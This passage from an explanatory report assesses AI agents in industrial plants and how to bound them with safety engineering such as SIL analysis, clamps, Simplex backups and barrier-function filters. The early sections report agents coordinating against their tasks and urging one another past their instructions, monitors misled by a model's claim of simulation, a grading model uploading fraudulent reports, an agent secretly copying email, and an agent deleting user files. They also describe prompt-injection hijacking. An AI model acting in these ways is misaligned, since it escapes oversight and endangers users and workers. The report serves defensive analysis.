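Language-model agents can pass each other goals as well as data. In the Hugging Face incident, agents with separate tasks found ways to exchange messages and divided the work, and some stopped working on their own tasks. OpenAI found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. One agent paused because its next step went beyond its instructions. Another then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A production manager can put similar pressure on an operator who wants to stop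 a job.

Using one AI to check another's work creates the same kind of dependence. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Forlini reports that in an OpenAI case from October 6, a model assigned to grade evaluations tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

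### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions into an email, website or document that an agent will read. NIST calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. For example, an attacker without access to a plant's network could add hidden text to a contractor's inspection report, instructing the agent to record a relief valve as tested.

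*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. It reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that no model resisted them all. The research team included staff of several AI companies and of the British and American governments' AI institutes.

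On Gray Swan's tracker, models again differed widely, this time in how well they resisted prompt injection. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's downloadable Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Argon resisted best, but another Google model cheated in well over half of its runs, so a plant owner can't assume that a developer that does well on one risk does well on the other.

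Training a model to resist prompt injection may have side effects. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects this training was the cause but isn't certain, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*.

A reinforcement-learning controller takes only numbers as input, so it cannot mistake data for instructions. An attacker could mislead it by falsifying its sensor readings, but the same attack works on conventional controllers.

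### Incidents in operational technology

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a plant's own AI agent causing an incident in operational technology. That is only slightly reassuring, because very few agents have been in a position to cause one. OpenAI was also slow to find its own cases, which suggests that a plant could have had minor incidents without noticing.

In the nearest real case, an outside attacker broke into the office network of a Mexican water utility in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server linked to the utility's industrial systems, according to *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos. The attacker's attempt to enter those systems failed, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that investigators found no evidence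 of a compromise there.

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested how far such an attack could go on a laboratory copy of a factory's control network. AI models achieved all eight of the firm's attack objectives, and in the last test they moved a robotic arm, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The test rules required a human to approve any physical action. Outside the laboratory, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states in the six months to October and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

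### Would an agent in a plant behave the same way?

A plant agent will probably cause less trouble than the agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could write and run programs and had found a way to the internet. Anthropic's models had also been told to carry out a cyberattack and lacked the safeguards of its released products, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A plant agent might control only a feed rate, a temperature setpoint and a coolant flow, each within fixed limits. It couldn't use those three settings to break into another system, however long it persisted with an impossible task.

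Agents have also exceeded their tasks outside tests. According to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent.

Agents in plants also face problems that have no permitted solution, such as the severe loss of condenser cooling in the simulated acetone plant. An agent told to keep production going would then be in much the same position as OpenAI's agents with their 198 unsolved tasks, unless shutting down or calling for help also counted as success. Workers under pressure to finish a job also take risks they would otherwise refuse, which is partly why plants use interlocks and require permits before anyone opens equipment or enters a vessel.

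The Claude incidents are also relevant to how plants may use digital twins. An agent testing ideas on a twin will appropriately take many actions that would be dangerous in the real plant. If a configuration error connected it to the live plant, it might keep experimenting. Mythos 5 kept treating real systems as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. A good digital twin is meant to resemble the plant as closely as possible, which could make the same mistake harder to notice.

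Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that operators of critical infrastructure should treat the escapes as near-misses. His company sells to those operators, but the comparison to near-misses such as the uninvestigated releases at Texas City is reasonable.

How far the evidence applies depends mainly on what an agent is allowed to do. Joakim Eriksson, who built the timber-dryer simulator at RISE, told Elektroniktidningen that an agent is exactly as dangerous as its tools let it be. A controller with three bounded setpoints can still choose badly within its limits, but it has little in common with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A maintenance or engineering agent that reads thousands of documents, sends messages and edits records is more like them. Companies have mostly started with maintenance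 and engineering agents because these cannot move a valve, but some of them may be able to change the records that people consult before opening one.

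## How much caution do the risks justify?

Any agent with authority over a plant will sometimes make wrong decisions. Most do no harm, because a safeguard stops them or the process can absorb them. Engineers in hazardous industries have a standard way to estimate how often a fault will get past every safeguard, and rough limits on how often is acceptable. Both help in judging an agent, but the estimate depends on an assumption that agents can easily violate.

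### Tolerable risk

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risk into three regions. Above an upper limit, a company must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Below a lower limit, following good practice is usually enough. Between the two limits, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding any further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

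The limits apply to a person's yearly chance of dying in an accident. According to the consultancy Risktec, hazardous industries generally use an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and a lower limit of 1 in a million for both. HSE chose the upper limit for workers because it roughly matched the risk in the most dangerous jobs, such as mining and deep-sea fishing. Risktec considers that limit lenient for an oil or chemical plant.

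Companies often misapply such targets, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. One easy mistake is to compare the risk of a single type of accident with a limit that covers everything that could kill a person at the site.

### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 grades the reliability of each safety function, such as cutting off a column's feed when the liquid level is too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each requiring ten times the reliability of the one below.

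| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, if the function runs constantly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

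The middle column gives the probability of failure on demand, which applies to functions that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown.

These numbers cover random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. The software company itemis explains that faults in software or specifications have no meaningful probability of this kind, so the standard also sets requirements for how developers work at each level. An agent's bad decisions come mostly from its training, instructions and data, so a high success rate in tests doesn't qualify it for a safety integrity level.

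### A worked example

In layer-of-protection analysis, engineers estimate how often one event that could lead to an accident happens, then multiply that rate by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. After petrol overflowed from a tank and exploded at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005, a task group suggested that fuel depots use the method to choose safety integrity levels more consistently. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill of fuel storage tanks* examined how depots applied it.

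The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An agent makes 100 decisions a day, and 1 in 10,000 would cause an explosion if nothing stopped it. A validator misses 1 in 100 of these unsafe decisions. An operator who must approve each change misses 1 in 10 of those the validator misses. The safety instrumented system fails 5 times in 1,000, which puts it at SIL 2.

| Stage | Share that is unsafe or gets through | Unsafe decisions left per year |
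|---|---|---|
| Agent, 36,500 decisions a year | 1 in 10,000 | 3.65 |
| Validator | 1 in 100 | 0.0365 |
| Operator | 1 in 10 | 0.00365 |
| Safety instrumented system | 5 in 1,000 | 0.000018 |

The result is about 1.8 explosions per 100,000 years. Suppose an explosion would kill a particular worker if it happened during her shifts, which take up a fifth of the year. Her yearly risk of dying from this hazard would then be about 3.7 in a million, slightly above the lower limit and far below the upper one. An agent that makes a potentially explosive mistake every 100 days could therefore be tolerable if its safeguards worked as assumed.

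An assessor might not accept those assumptions. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 allows a claim of less than a tenfold reduction in risk for the ordinary control system when it serves as a layer of protection, according to Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016). That rules out claiming that a validator running in that system misses only 1 in 100. If the assumed miss rate is 1 in 10, the result rises to 1.8 explosions per 10,000 years.

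The laboratory's definition of the control system also includes operators' actions. An assessor might therefore count the validator and the operator as a single layer, which would raise the rate to about one explosion in 550 years.

When designers treat an ordinary control system as a possible cause of accidents, the standard also bars them from assuming a rate lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. The agent in the example fails at about 40 times that rate.

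### When one error defeats several safeguards

The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the agent sends the operator a convincing but wrong explanation with each unsafe change, and the operator always believes it. The operator then stops none of the unsafe changes, and the estimate rises tenfold, to 1.8 explosions per 10,000 years.

If the agent and the validator also rely on the same false sensor reading, the validator may not stop anything either. That leaves only the safety instrumented system, and the expected rate rises to about one explosion every 55 years. The worker's risk is then 3.7 in 1,000 a year, well above the upper limit, even though the agent's accuracy has not changed.

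If the validator shares the agent's blind spots on just 1 in 20 of the unsafe decisions and catches 99% of the others, it misses about 6% overall instead of 1%, which makes explosions about six times as frequent.

The agent would have to make a tenth as many unsafe decisions to make up for losing the operator's check, and a thousandth as many to make up for losing the validator as well. It may be easier for a plant owner to give the validator its own sensor than to find an agent that accurate. A high average score can also mislead, because most decisions are routine, while agents and operators are both more likely to make mistakes in unusual conditions.

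Shared errors also change which safety system the plant needs. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula:

PFD = h / d

PFD is the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand, h is the tolerable accident rate and d is how often the plant needs the function. If the owner will tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years, the highest acceptable failure probability in the original example is about 5.5 in 1,000, which is SIL 2. If the operator's check is worthless, the safety system faces ten times as many demands, so the limit drops to about 5.5 in 10,000, which is SIL 3.

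British guidance can also be used to estimate what independence is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It said the most a company should have to spend might be ten times the benefit, with the highest multiple for risks near the upper limit.

If an explosion would kill five people, restoring the operator's independence would be worth about £1,350 a year, and the company might have to spend up to £13,500. Restoring the independence of both the operator and the validator would be worth about £150,000 a year. In that case, the worker's risk starts above the upper limit, so the company would have to act almost regardless of cost. These figures exclude damage to the plant and the environment.

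### What testing can prove

The example assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the agent's decisions is unsafe. Engineers can check such a figure by testing, but the number of tests they need rises quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. The calculation that required about 300 clean runs for a 1% failure rate works for any rate p. The chance of n safe decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be 5% or less, so n must be at least about 3/p.

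| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free decisions needed | Time at 100 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 82 years |

The last row corresponds to the 99.9999% accuracy that Honeywell says its customers demand. The best score in several of the simulator studies was ten successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. All these figures assume that the test decisions resemble those the agent will face in use.

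This difficulty is much older than language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

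Fixing faults during the tests doesn't help enough, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to build up confidence again after each change. They also have to do this when a supplier replaces a language model with a newer version.

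Butler and Finelli allowed for one exception, a system that acts slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A plant agent might qualify. If each simulated decision took 40 seconds, three million decisions would take almost four years on one computer but about two weeks on a hundred.

In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They warn that the main doubt is then whether the test itself is sound, including whether the software that checks the results is correct. For an AI agent at a plant, engineers would also have to check whether the simulator behaves like the plant in the rare conditions that matter most.

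Testing is even less able to show that safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that vote on each output, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. Each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If shared mistakes actually made it fail once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers would conclude that the system was about 300 times more reliable than it was.

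Shared mistakes are common in practice. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the next fail too. Similarly, an agent, a second language model that checks it, and a tired operator could all mishandle an unfamiliar fault in a plant. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear evidence that using separate versions brings some gain in reliability over a single version. But plant owners should not multiply the failure rates of two AI models as if their failures were independent.

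A good operating record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone whose only evidence is that a system has run for a certain time without failing should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. On that basis, the four years without model-related problems at Yokkaichi would justify a 50% chance of another four. The real chance is probably higher, because the engineers there also have test results and know how the controller's limits work.

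The same reasoning applies to a supplier's reputation. After n successes in n projects, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A supplier that has succeeded in all ten of its installations would still have an estimated 1 in 12 chance of failing on the eleventh, even if all the plants were alike.

Engineers still disagree about what to conclude from these limits. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that some respected practitioners oppose assigning probabilities to design faults at all, while others argue that systems should be certified without proof because proof is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They also say they have not set a fixed limit on what can be proved, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical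 testing of software at SIL 4, while acknowledging that such reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a partial solution that pairs a complex channel, whose failure rate engineers can measure, with one so simple that it may contain no design fault at all. The chance that both fail is at most the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple one has any fault. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound doesn't assume that the channels fail independently. Unlike an AI model, an interlock is a natural candidate for the simple channel.

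### The cost of waiting

These limits on proof could justify keeping agents away from controls indefinitely only if plants were safe without agents. The fair comparison is between agents and the people who now run the plants, under the conditions in which those people work.

At Texas City, those conditions were poor. The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), its final report on the accident, found that the operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and slept five or six hours a night. BP had estimated that running his three units would take 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in steady operation, and he was also starting up part of one of them. The only supervisor with experience of that unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. An agent would not have been tired, but better staffing would also have helped.

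An agent's help could prevent the most harm during start-ups. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, found from 15 years of data that incidents were ten times as likely during start-up as in normal operation. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, puts the figure at five times. But plants have few records of start-ups, so there is little evidence that an agent can help with them.

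Automation can also keep people away from danger. The CSB reports that all 15 people who died were in or around contractors' trailers, some only 37 metres from the unit. The remedy was an industry standard that banned lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, and it did not involve AI. An agent could reduce other exposure, for example by making fewer trips necessary to open valves by hand during an upset. Halving the time a worker spends near a hazard roughly halves her risk from it.

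Experienced staff retire, and their knowledge may go with them. Vyas and colleagues cite uneven expertise across shifts as one difficulty in handling faults. An agent that could find and explain experienced operators' records would help a new operator on a night shift. It could do this without controlling the plant, so the loss of experts is a stronger argument for advisory agents than for closed-loop ones.

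Much the same is true of energy. Lichtenberg reports that Honeywell customers who saved 7% with existing controls now ask whether AI can save another 30% or 40%, but this is only a hope so far. Evonik reported savings of about 6% with operators making every decision. A company that uses AI but withholds closed-loop control therefore loses only the extra savings that automatic action would bring, while one that refuses to use AI at all also loses the savings possible with operators in charge.

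Waiting to use an agent can lead to more deaths or fewer, depending on how independent the plant's safeguards are. Owners can investigate this before they hand over control. Suppose people running the plant in the earlier example without an agent would cause one explosion every 10,000 years, and the agent would prevent half of these. Over 100,000 years, it would prevent five explosions and cause 1.8. If 1,000 such plants waited ten years, the delay would lead to about 0.3 more explosions on average. But if the agent also misled the operators, it would cause 18 explosions for every five it prevented, and the same delay would prevent more than one.

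### Would an agent have noticed the overfilled column?

Texas City is a hard test for an agent because the false level reading was reassuring. The reading fell slowly, as the operator expected during heating, and an agent that trusted it would have made the same mistake he did.

Other measurements contradicted the level reading. At 10:10 a.m., about 20,000 barrels a day were entering the column and the display showed 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was false, because the outlet valve was shut, but even the displayed figures implied that about 105,000 litres an hour were accumulating, enough to raise the level in the column by 9 metres an hour. At that rate, the liquid would rise through the transmitter's entire 1.5-metre span in about ten minutes. By then, an agent comparing the flows with the level should have become suspicious, and after an hour it would have been hard to argue that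 all the missing liquid was in the surrounding pipes.

The silence of the separate high-level alarm was another clue. It should have sounded at a level equal to about 78% on the transmitter, but the transmitter read 97% when the start-up resumed, so one of the two had to be wrong. The operators did not know the alarm's setting, but an agent with the right records could have known it.

An agent with access to both flows and the alarm setting would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the problem. It might also have missed it, as the agents in the RISE timber-dryer test missed a drifting sensor, or noticed it and then dismissed it. The operator thought the level was falling because the column was warming up and liquid was moving into other equipment, and a language model could easily have produced the same explanation.

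The plant's history would also have been a poor guide. Most of the unit's 19 start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedures, and high levels were common, so a controller trained on those records could have learned that an overfilled column was normal. An agent using the plant's data sheets would have shared the level transmitter's error. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the transmitter was calibrated from those sheets, which had probably not changed since 1975.

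Simpler tools could have done the job. The control system showed incoming and outgoing flows on different screens and did not calculate the difference between them. After a similar accident at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, HSE had recommended that control systems show the balance between these flows where appropriate.

Even the ordinary level controller might have prevented the accident. The start-up procedure called for it to run automatically with a setpoint of 50%. The faulty reading never fell below 78% during the critical hours, so the controller would have kept opening the outlet valve. The operator had closed the valve by hand, partly because he believed he had been told not to send the heavy product to storage. An agent that received the same mistaken instruction might have kept the valve closed too.

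A language-model agent could have been most useful before the start-up began. Operators had reported that the transmitter was faulty, and supervisors had postponed the repair. A supervisor stopped technicians from finishing their alarm checks, then signed the checks off as complete. The storage tanks seemed to be full, so shift directors left a meeting that morning understanding that the unit would not start, but nobody told the operators. An agent with access to the repair orders, logbooks and start-up checklist, but no control over equipment, could have found several of these contradictions.

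The CSB concluded early in its investigation that the column should not have been started while its level indicator, alarm and a control valve were malfunctioning. BP's supervisors knew about some of these faults and started it anyway, so a warning from software might not have stopped them. The accident is a fairly strong argument for using an agent to check and report, but a much weaker one for letting an agent control the column.

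### Matching caution to the possible harm

HSE asks companies in its guidance to make their analysis proportionate to the hazard, and the same rule suits AI agents. An owner should demand more evidence, and give an agent less authority, when a wrong action could kill people, would be irreversible, or would take effect before anyone could respond. The owner can relax these demands where a mistake would develop slowly, stay within fixed limits and leave time to recover.

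An agent that adjusts steam to a distillation column by up to 1% an hour, within a range engineers have tested, needs far less scrutiny than one that sets the feed to a heat-producing reactor. A bad steam setting might spoil some product before an operator corrected it, but a bad feed setting could start a runaway reaction.

That order can reverse when an agent and its safeguards can fail from the same cause. If the column's agent, validator and high-level trip all depended on one level transmitter, the small steam adjustments could be more dangerous than feed changes to a reactor with separate sensors and an independent shutdown. An owner therefore cannot decide how much caution an agent needs based only on what it controls.

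## How can an agent be kept within safe limits?

Engineers cannot currently prove that a large language model will always choose a safe action, and tests cannot rule out rare failures. Engineers can instead limit what the agent can do, using components simple enough to check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining a learned controller's authority, so that it acts freely only while the conditions that make this safe still hold.

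Training alone does not guarantee that an agent will stay within safe limits. Developers often subtract reward when a controller breaks a limit, but *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that the controller may still choose a heavily penalised action in unfamiliar conditions. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) simulated a reactor, modelled on a real incident, that can run away above 480 K (207°C). Crossing that temperature ended the training run and incurred a 100,000-point penalty, yet the learning algorithm crossed it at least once in both trials. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that a plant needs its limits to hold at every moment, not just on average.

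### Limits on values and rates

The simplest restriction is a clamp, fixed software outside the agent that moves any out-of-range setpoint to the nearest permitted value. A second clamp can limit how fast the setpoint changes. For example, *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated salt-cooled nuclear reactor that may run at 50% to 100% of full power and change by at most 5% of full power per minute. If an agent asked to go from 100% to 20%, the first clamp would raise the setpoint to 50% and the second would spread the change over at least ten minutes.

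Clamps stop misplaced decimal points, invented values and sudden jumps, and engineers can test them exhaustively. But a simple clamp doesn't account for the state of the plant. A feed rate that is safe with full cooling may be dangerous with half of it, and two setpoints that are each within range may be unsafe together.

Engineers can also restrict what the agent adjusts. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes*, experts design the operating recipe and the ordinary feedback controllers, and the agent tunes only their settings, within a range the experts consider safe. The process therefore runs acceptably even early in training.

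A reference governor is a more sophisticated clamp that uses a model of the plant and its current state. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes the standard version, which moves the setpoint from its old value towards the requested one:

new setpoint = old setpoint + κ × (requested setpoint − old setpoint)

The governor applies the largest fraction κ of the requested change, between 0 and 1, for which the model predicts that the plant will stay within its limits. If the old temperature setpoint is 80°C, the agent requests 90°C and the largest safe κ is 0.6, the new setpoint is 86°C. In *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025), a setpoint is allowed only if the plant would stay within its limits if that setpoint were held indefinitely.

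A governor can fail if its model is wrong. It can also fail if the plant changes, because keeping the old setpoint may then lead to a violation, and there may be no κ between 0 and 1 that prevents it.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Another approach is to let the agent run the process with a simpler controller ready to take over. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, and they first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a plant, the safe controller could be the conventional one that ran the unit before the AI was installed.

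The monitor can also return control to the agent once the process is safe and stable, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). The thresholds for taking control and returning it should be well apart. If the monitor took over at 95°C and handed back at 94.9°C, control could switch back and forth continually. Handing back at 85°C would let the process settle first.

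A monitor without a backup can only raise an alarm, and whoever hears it must then step in. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore counts a system as runtime assurance only if it has both a backup and a condition for switching to it.

The monitor responds to the state of the plant, not the agent's reasons, so this arrangement can stop a bad action whatever its cause, including an invented reading, a drifting model or a hijacked agent. The arrangement fails if the danger involves something the monitor doesn't measure or if the backup doesn't work.

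### Filters that correct single actions

Switching controllers discards everything the agent is doing, including the useful part. A shield rejects or replaces only the unsafe commands. A safety filter changes a command by the smallest amount that makes it safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a shield using the example of a hot-water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. The inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, to limit wear, must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If nothing flows out, the level can therefore rise by up to six litres before the valve can close. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 the level could reach 100.

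The shield has to stay on after training. An agent that trained behind it may have learned to request unsafe actions, because the shield always replaced them with safe ones.

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. The filter permits only actions that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is how fast *h* changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The closer the plant is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. At the limit, *h* is zero and must not fall further.

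Take a hypothetical tank with a base of 10 m² and a maximum level of 5 metres. If L is the level, h = 5 − L. The level rises by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by 10. With α = 0.1 per minute, the condition becomes:

inflow ≤ outflow + (5 − L)

Both flows are in cubic metres per minute. Suppose the outflow is 1 and the agent keeps requesting an inflow of 2.

| Level | Highest permitted inflow | Inflow after filtering |
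|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 m | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4.5 m | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The filter does nothing until the level reaches 4 metres. It then reduces the inflow gradually, so the level approaches 5 metres without passing it. With α = 1 per minute, the agent's request would pass unchanged up to 4.9 metres, which gives the agent more freedom but leaves less room for error. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) present a filter for industrial systems that is tuned with a single setting like α. They note that comparable filters typically act only at the boundary.

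A valid *h* is hard to find for a real unit with many linked temperatures, pressures and flows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main challenge, because the valves and pumps must always be strong enough to keep the plant inside the region that *h* defines. A filter can also make a process unstable by switching on and off, even if the process would be stable with the filter always on or always off, as Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026) show in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)*.

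### Acting while rescue is still possible

The tank example assumes that the inlet valve responds at once. If it responds more slowly, the backup has to act before the plant reaches its limit. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car that must brake long before it reaches the edge of a cliff. An agent should have control only in states from which its backup can keep the system safe throughout and bring it to a safe end state, which *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) calls the recoverable set.

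Take a reactor like the earlier example, at 80°C with coolant at 30°C and heat production that doubles with every 10°C rise, but with some cooling still in reserve. The temperature T changes, in degrees per minute, by:

dT/dt = 2^((T − 80)/10) − k × (T − 30)

The first term is heating by the reaction and the second is cooling. The factor k is 0.02 with the cooling valve in its normal position and 0.08 with the valve fully open. At 80°C and normal cooling, both terms equal 1, so the temperature is steady.

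Suppose a disturbance warms the reactor and the agent wrongly leaves the valve where it is. A backup controller can open the valve fully, which removes more heat than the reaction produces as long as the temperature is below about 106°C. But cold water takes time to reach the reactor, and the temperature keeps rising in the meantime. The table shows the highest temperature at which the backup can take over successfully.

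| Delay before extra cooling takes effect | Latest temperature for the switch |
|---|---|
| None | 106°C |
| 2 minutes | 99°C |
| 5 minutes | 94°C |

With a two-minute delay, a monitor that waited until 105°C would act too late. Full cooling could still bring the temperature down if it began at 105°C, but by the time it arrived, the reactor would be at about 119°C and producing about twice as much heat as the cooling could remove.

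The actual threshold should be lower still, to allow for slow or inaccurate thermometers. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets its threshold below the point where the backup controller would reach its maximum output, so the backup still has its full range available.

How much freedom the agent can have therefore depends on how good the backup is. Cutting the cooling delay from five minutes to two would give the agent about 5°C more room without changing the agent. A faster emergency measure, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction, could widen the safe region further. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) apply a similar idea to mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system chooses among several backup controllers according to the situation, and it stayed safe when they deliberately introduced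 faults.

### A safety system the agent cannot change

Clamps, monitors and filters are software, and an engineer may have designed them all around the same mistaken assumption. A hazardous plant therefore still needs an independent safety instrumented system. This system can send its status to the agent, but the agent should not be able to change the system's trip limits, reprogram it or bypass any of its functions for maintenance. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

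An agent without direct access to the safety system can still compromise it by editing documents that people use to maintain it. For example, an engineering agent might enter a wrong trip limit in a data sheet, and a technician might then load that limit into the system in good faith. A qualified person should therefore check any document affecting the safety system against an independent source.

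A safety system responds only to dangers that someone has designed a function to handle. The Texas City column had no automatic high-level shutdown, so even a fully independent safety system with the same functions would not have stopped the filling. The functions must also act early enough. In the reactor example, a trip at 105°C that relied only on the slow cooling water would come too late.

### Networks, permissions and logs

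Network design determines what a faulty or hijacked agent can reach. CISA and its partners recommend that plants push data out to the AI, preferably through one-way links, so that the AI has no lasting connection into the control network. This arrangement is enough for an agent that only gives advice.

A closed-loop agent needs a connection to the control system, but that connection can be tightly restricted. A gateway could accept only numbers for three named setpoints, pass them to the clamps, and refuse files, programs and login attempts. An attacker who took over the agent could send bad numbers for those setpoints but could not use the connection to reprogram a controller.

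An agent that searches maintenance records doesn't need permission to edit them, and one that optimises steady running could lose its write access during a start-up. CISA and its partners also advise operators to ask whether a product works without continuous internet access, and to keep control over when its AI features are on. If the AI fails, the process should revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

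Every action should go into a log that the agent cannot alter. The agencies recommend recording the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines, so investigators can tell who or what made a change. Vyas and colleagues would record each proposal, the information the agent retrieved, the validator's decision and the outcome.

A log does not prevent anything by itself, but it records how often safeguards intervened, a figure missing from the published accounts of Yokkaichi. If a filter corrected the agent twice in January and 40 times in February, something has changed, even if no accident or alarm followed.

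### Tests on simulated processes

In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues from the automation company ABB and Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested a safety layer on a simulation of three linked water tanks. They wanted a controller to learn about the process by trying different settings while every water level stayed between 45% and 87%. The safety layer combined a simple trusted model with a learned estimate of what that model left out. At each step, it adjusted the valves so that the process would move towards a stable state even if the estimate was wrong by as much as its stated margin.

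Without the safety layer, one tank with a target level of 45.2% dropped to 44.8%, which was 0.2 percentage points below the permitted band. With the layer, no level left the band in about 2,000 seconds of operation, a small improvement. In the same experiment, a version of the learned estimate gave margins for one tank that should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so only 54% of the time. Margins that are too narrow make the safe region look larger than it is.

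Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put a language-model agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in charge of the purity targets of a simulated distillation column. The agent proposed new targets every five minutes. A rate limiter slowed the changes, and a conventional predictive controller operated the column. In some runs, a gate also simulated the effects of each proposal 30 minutes ahead and checked them against nine limits. If a proposal failed, the gate substituted the last targets it had accepted.

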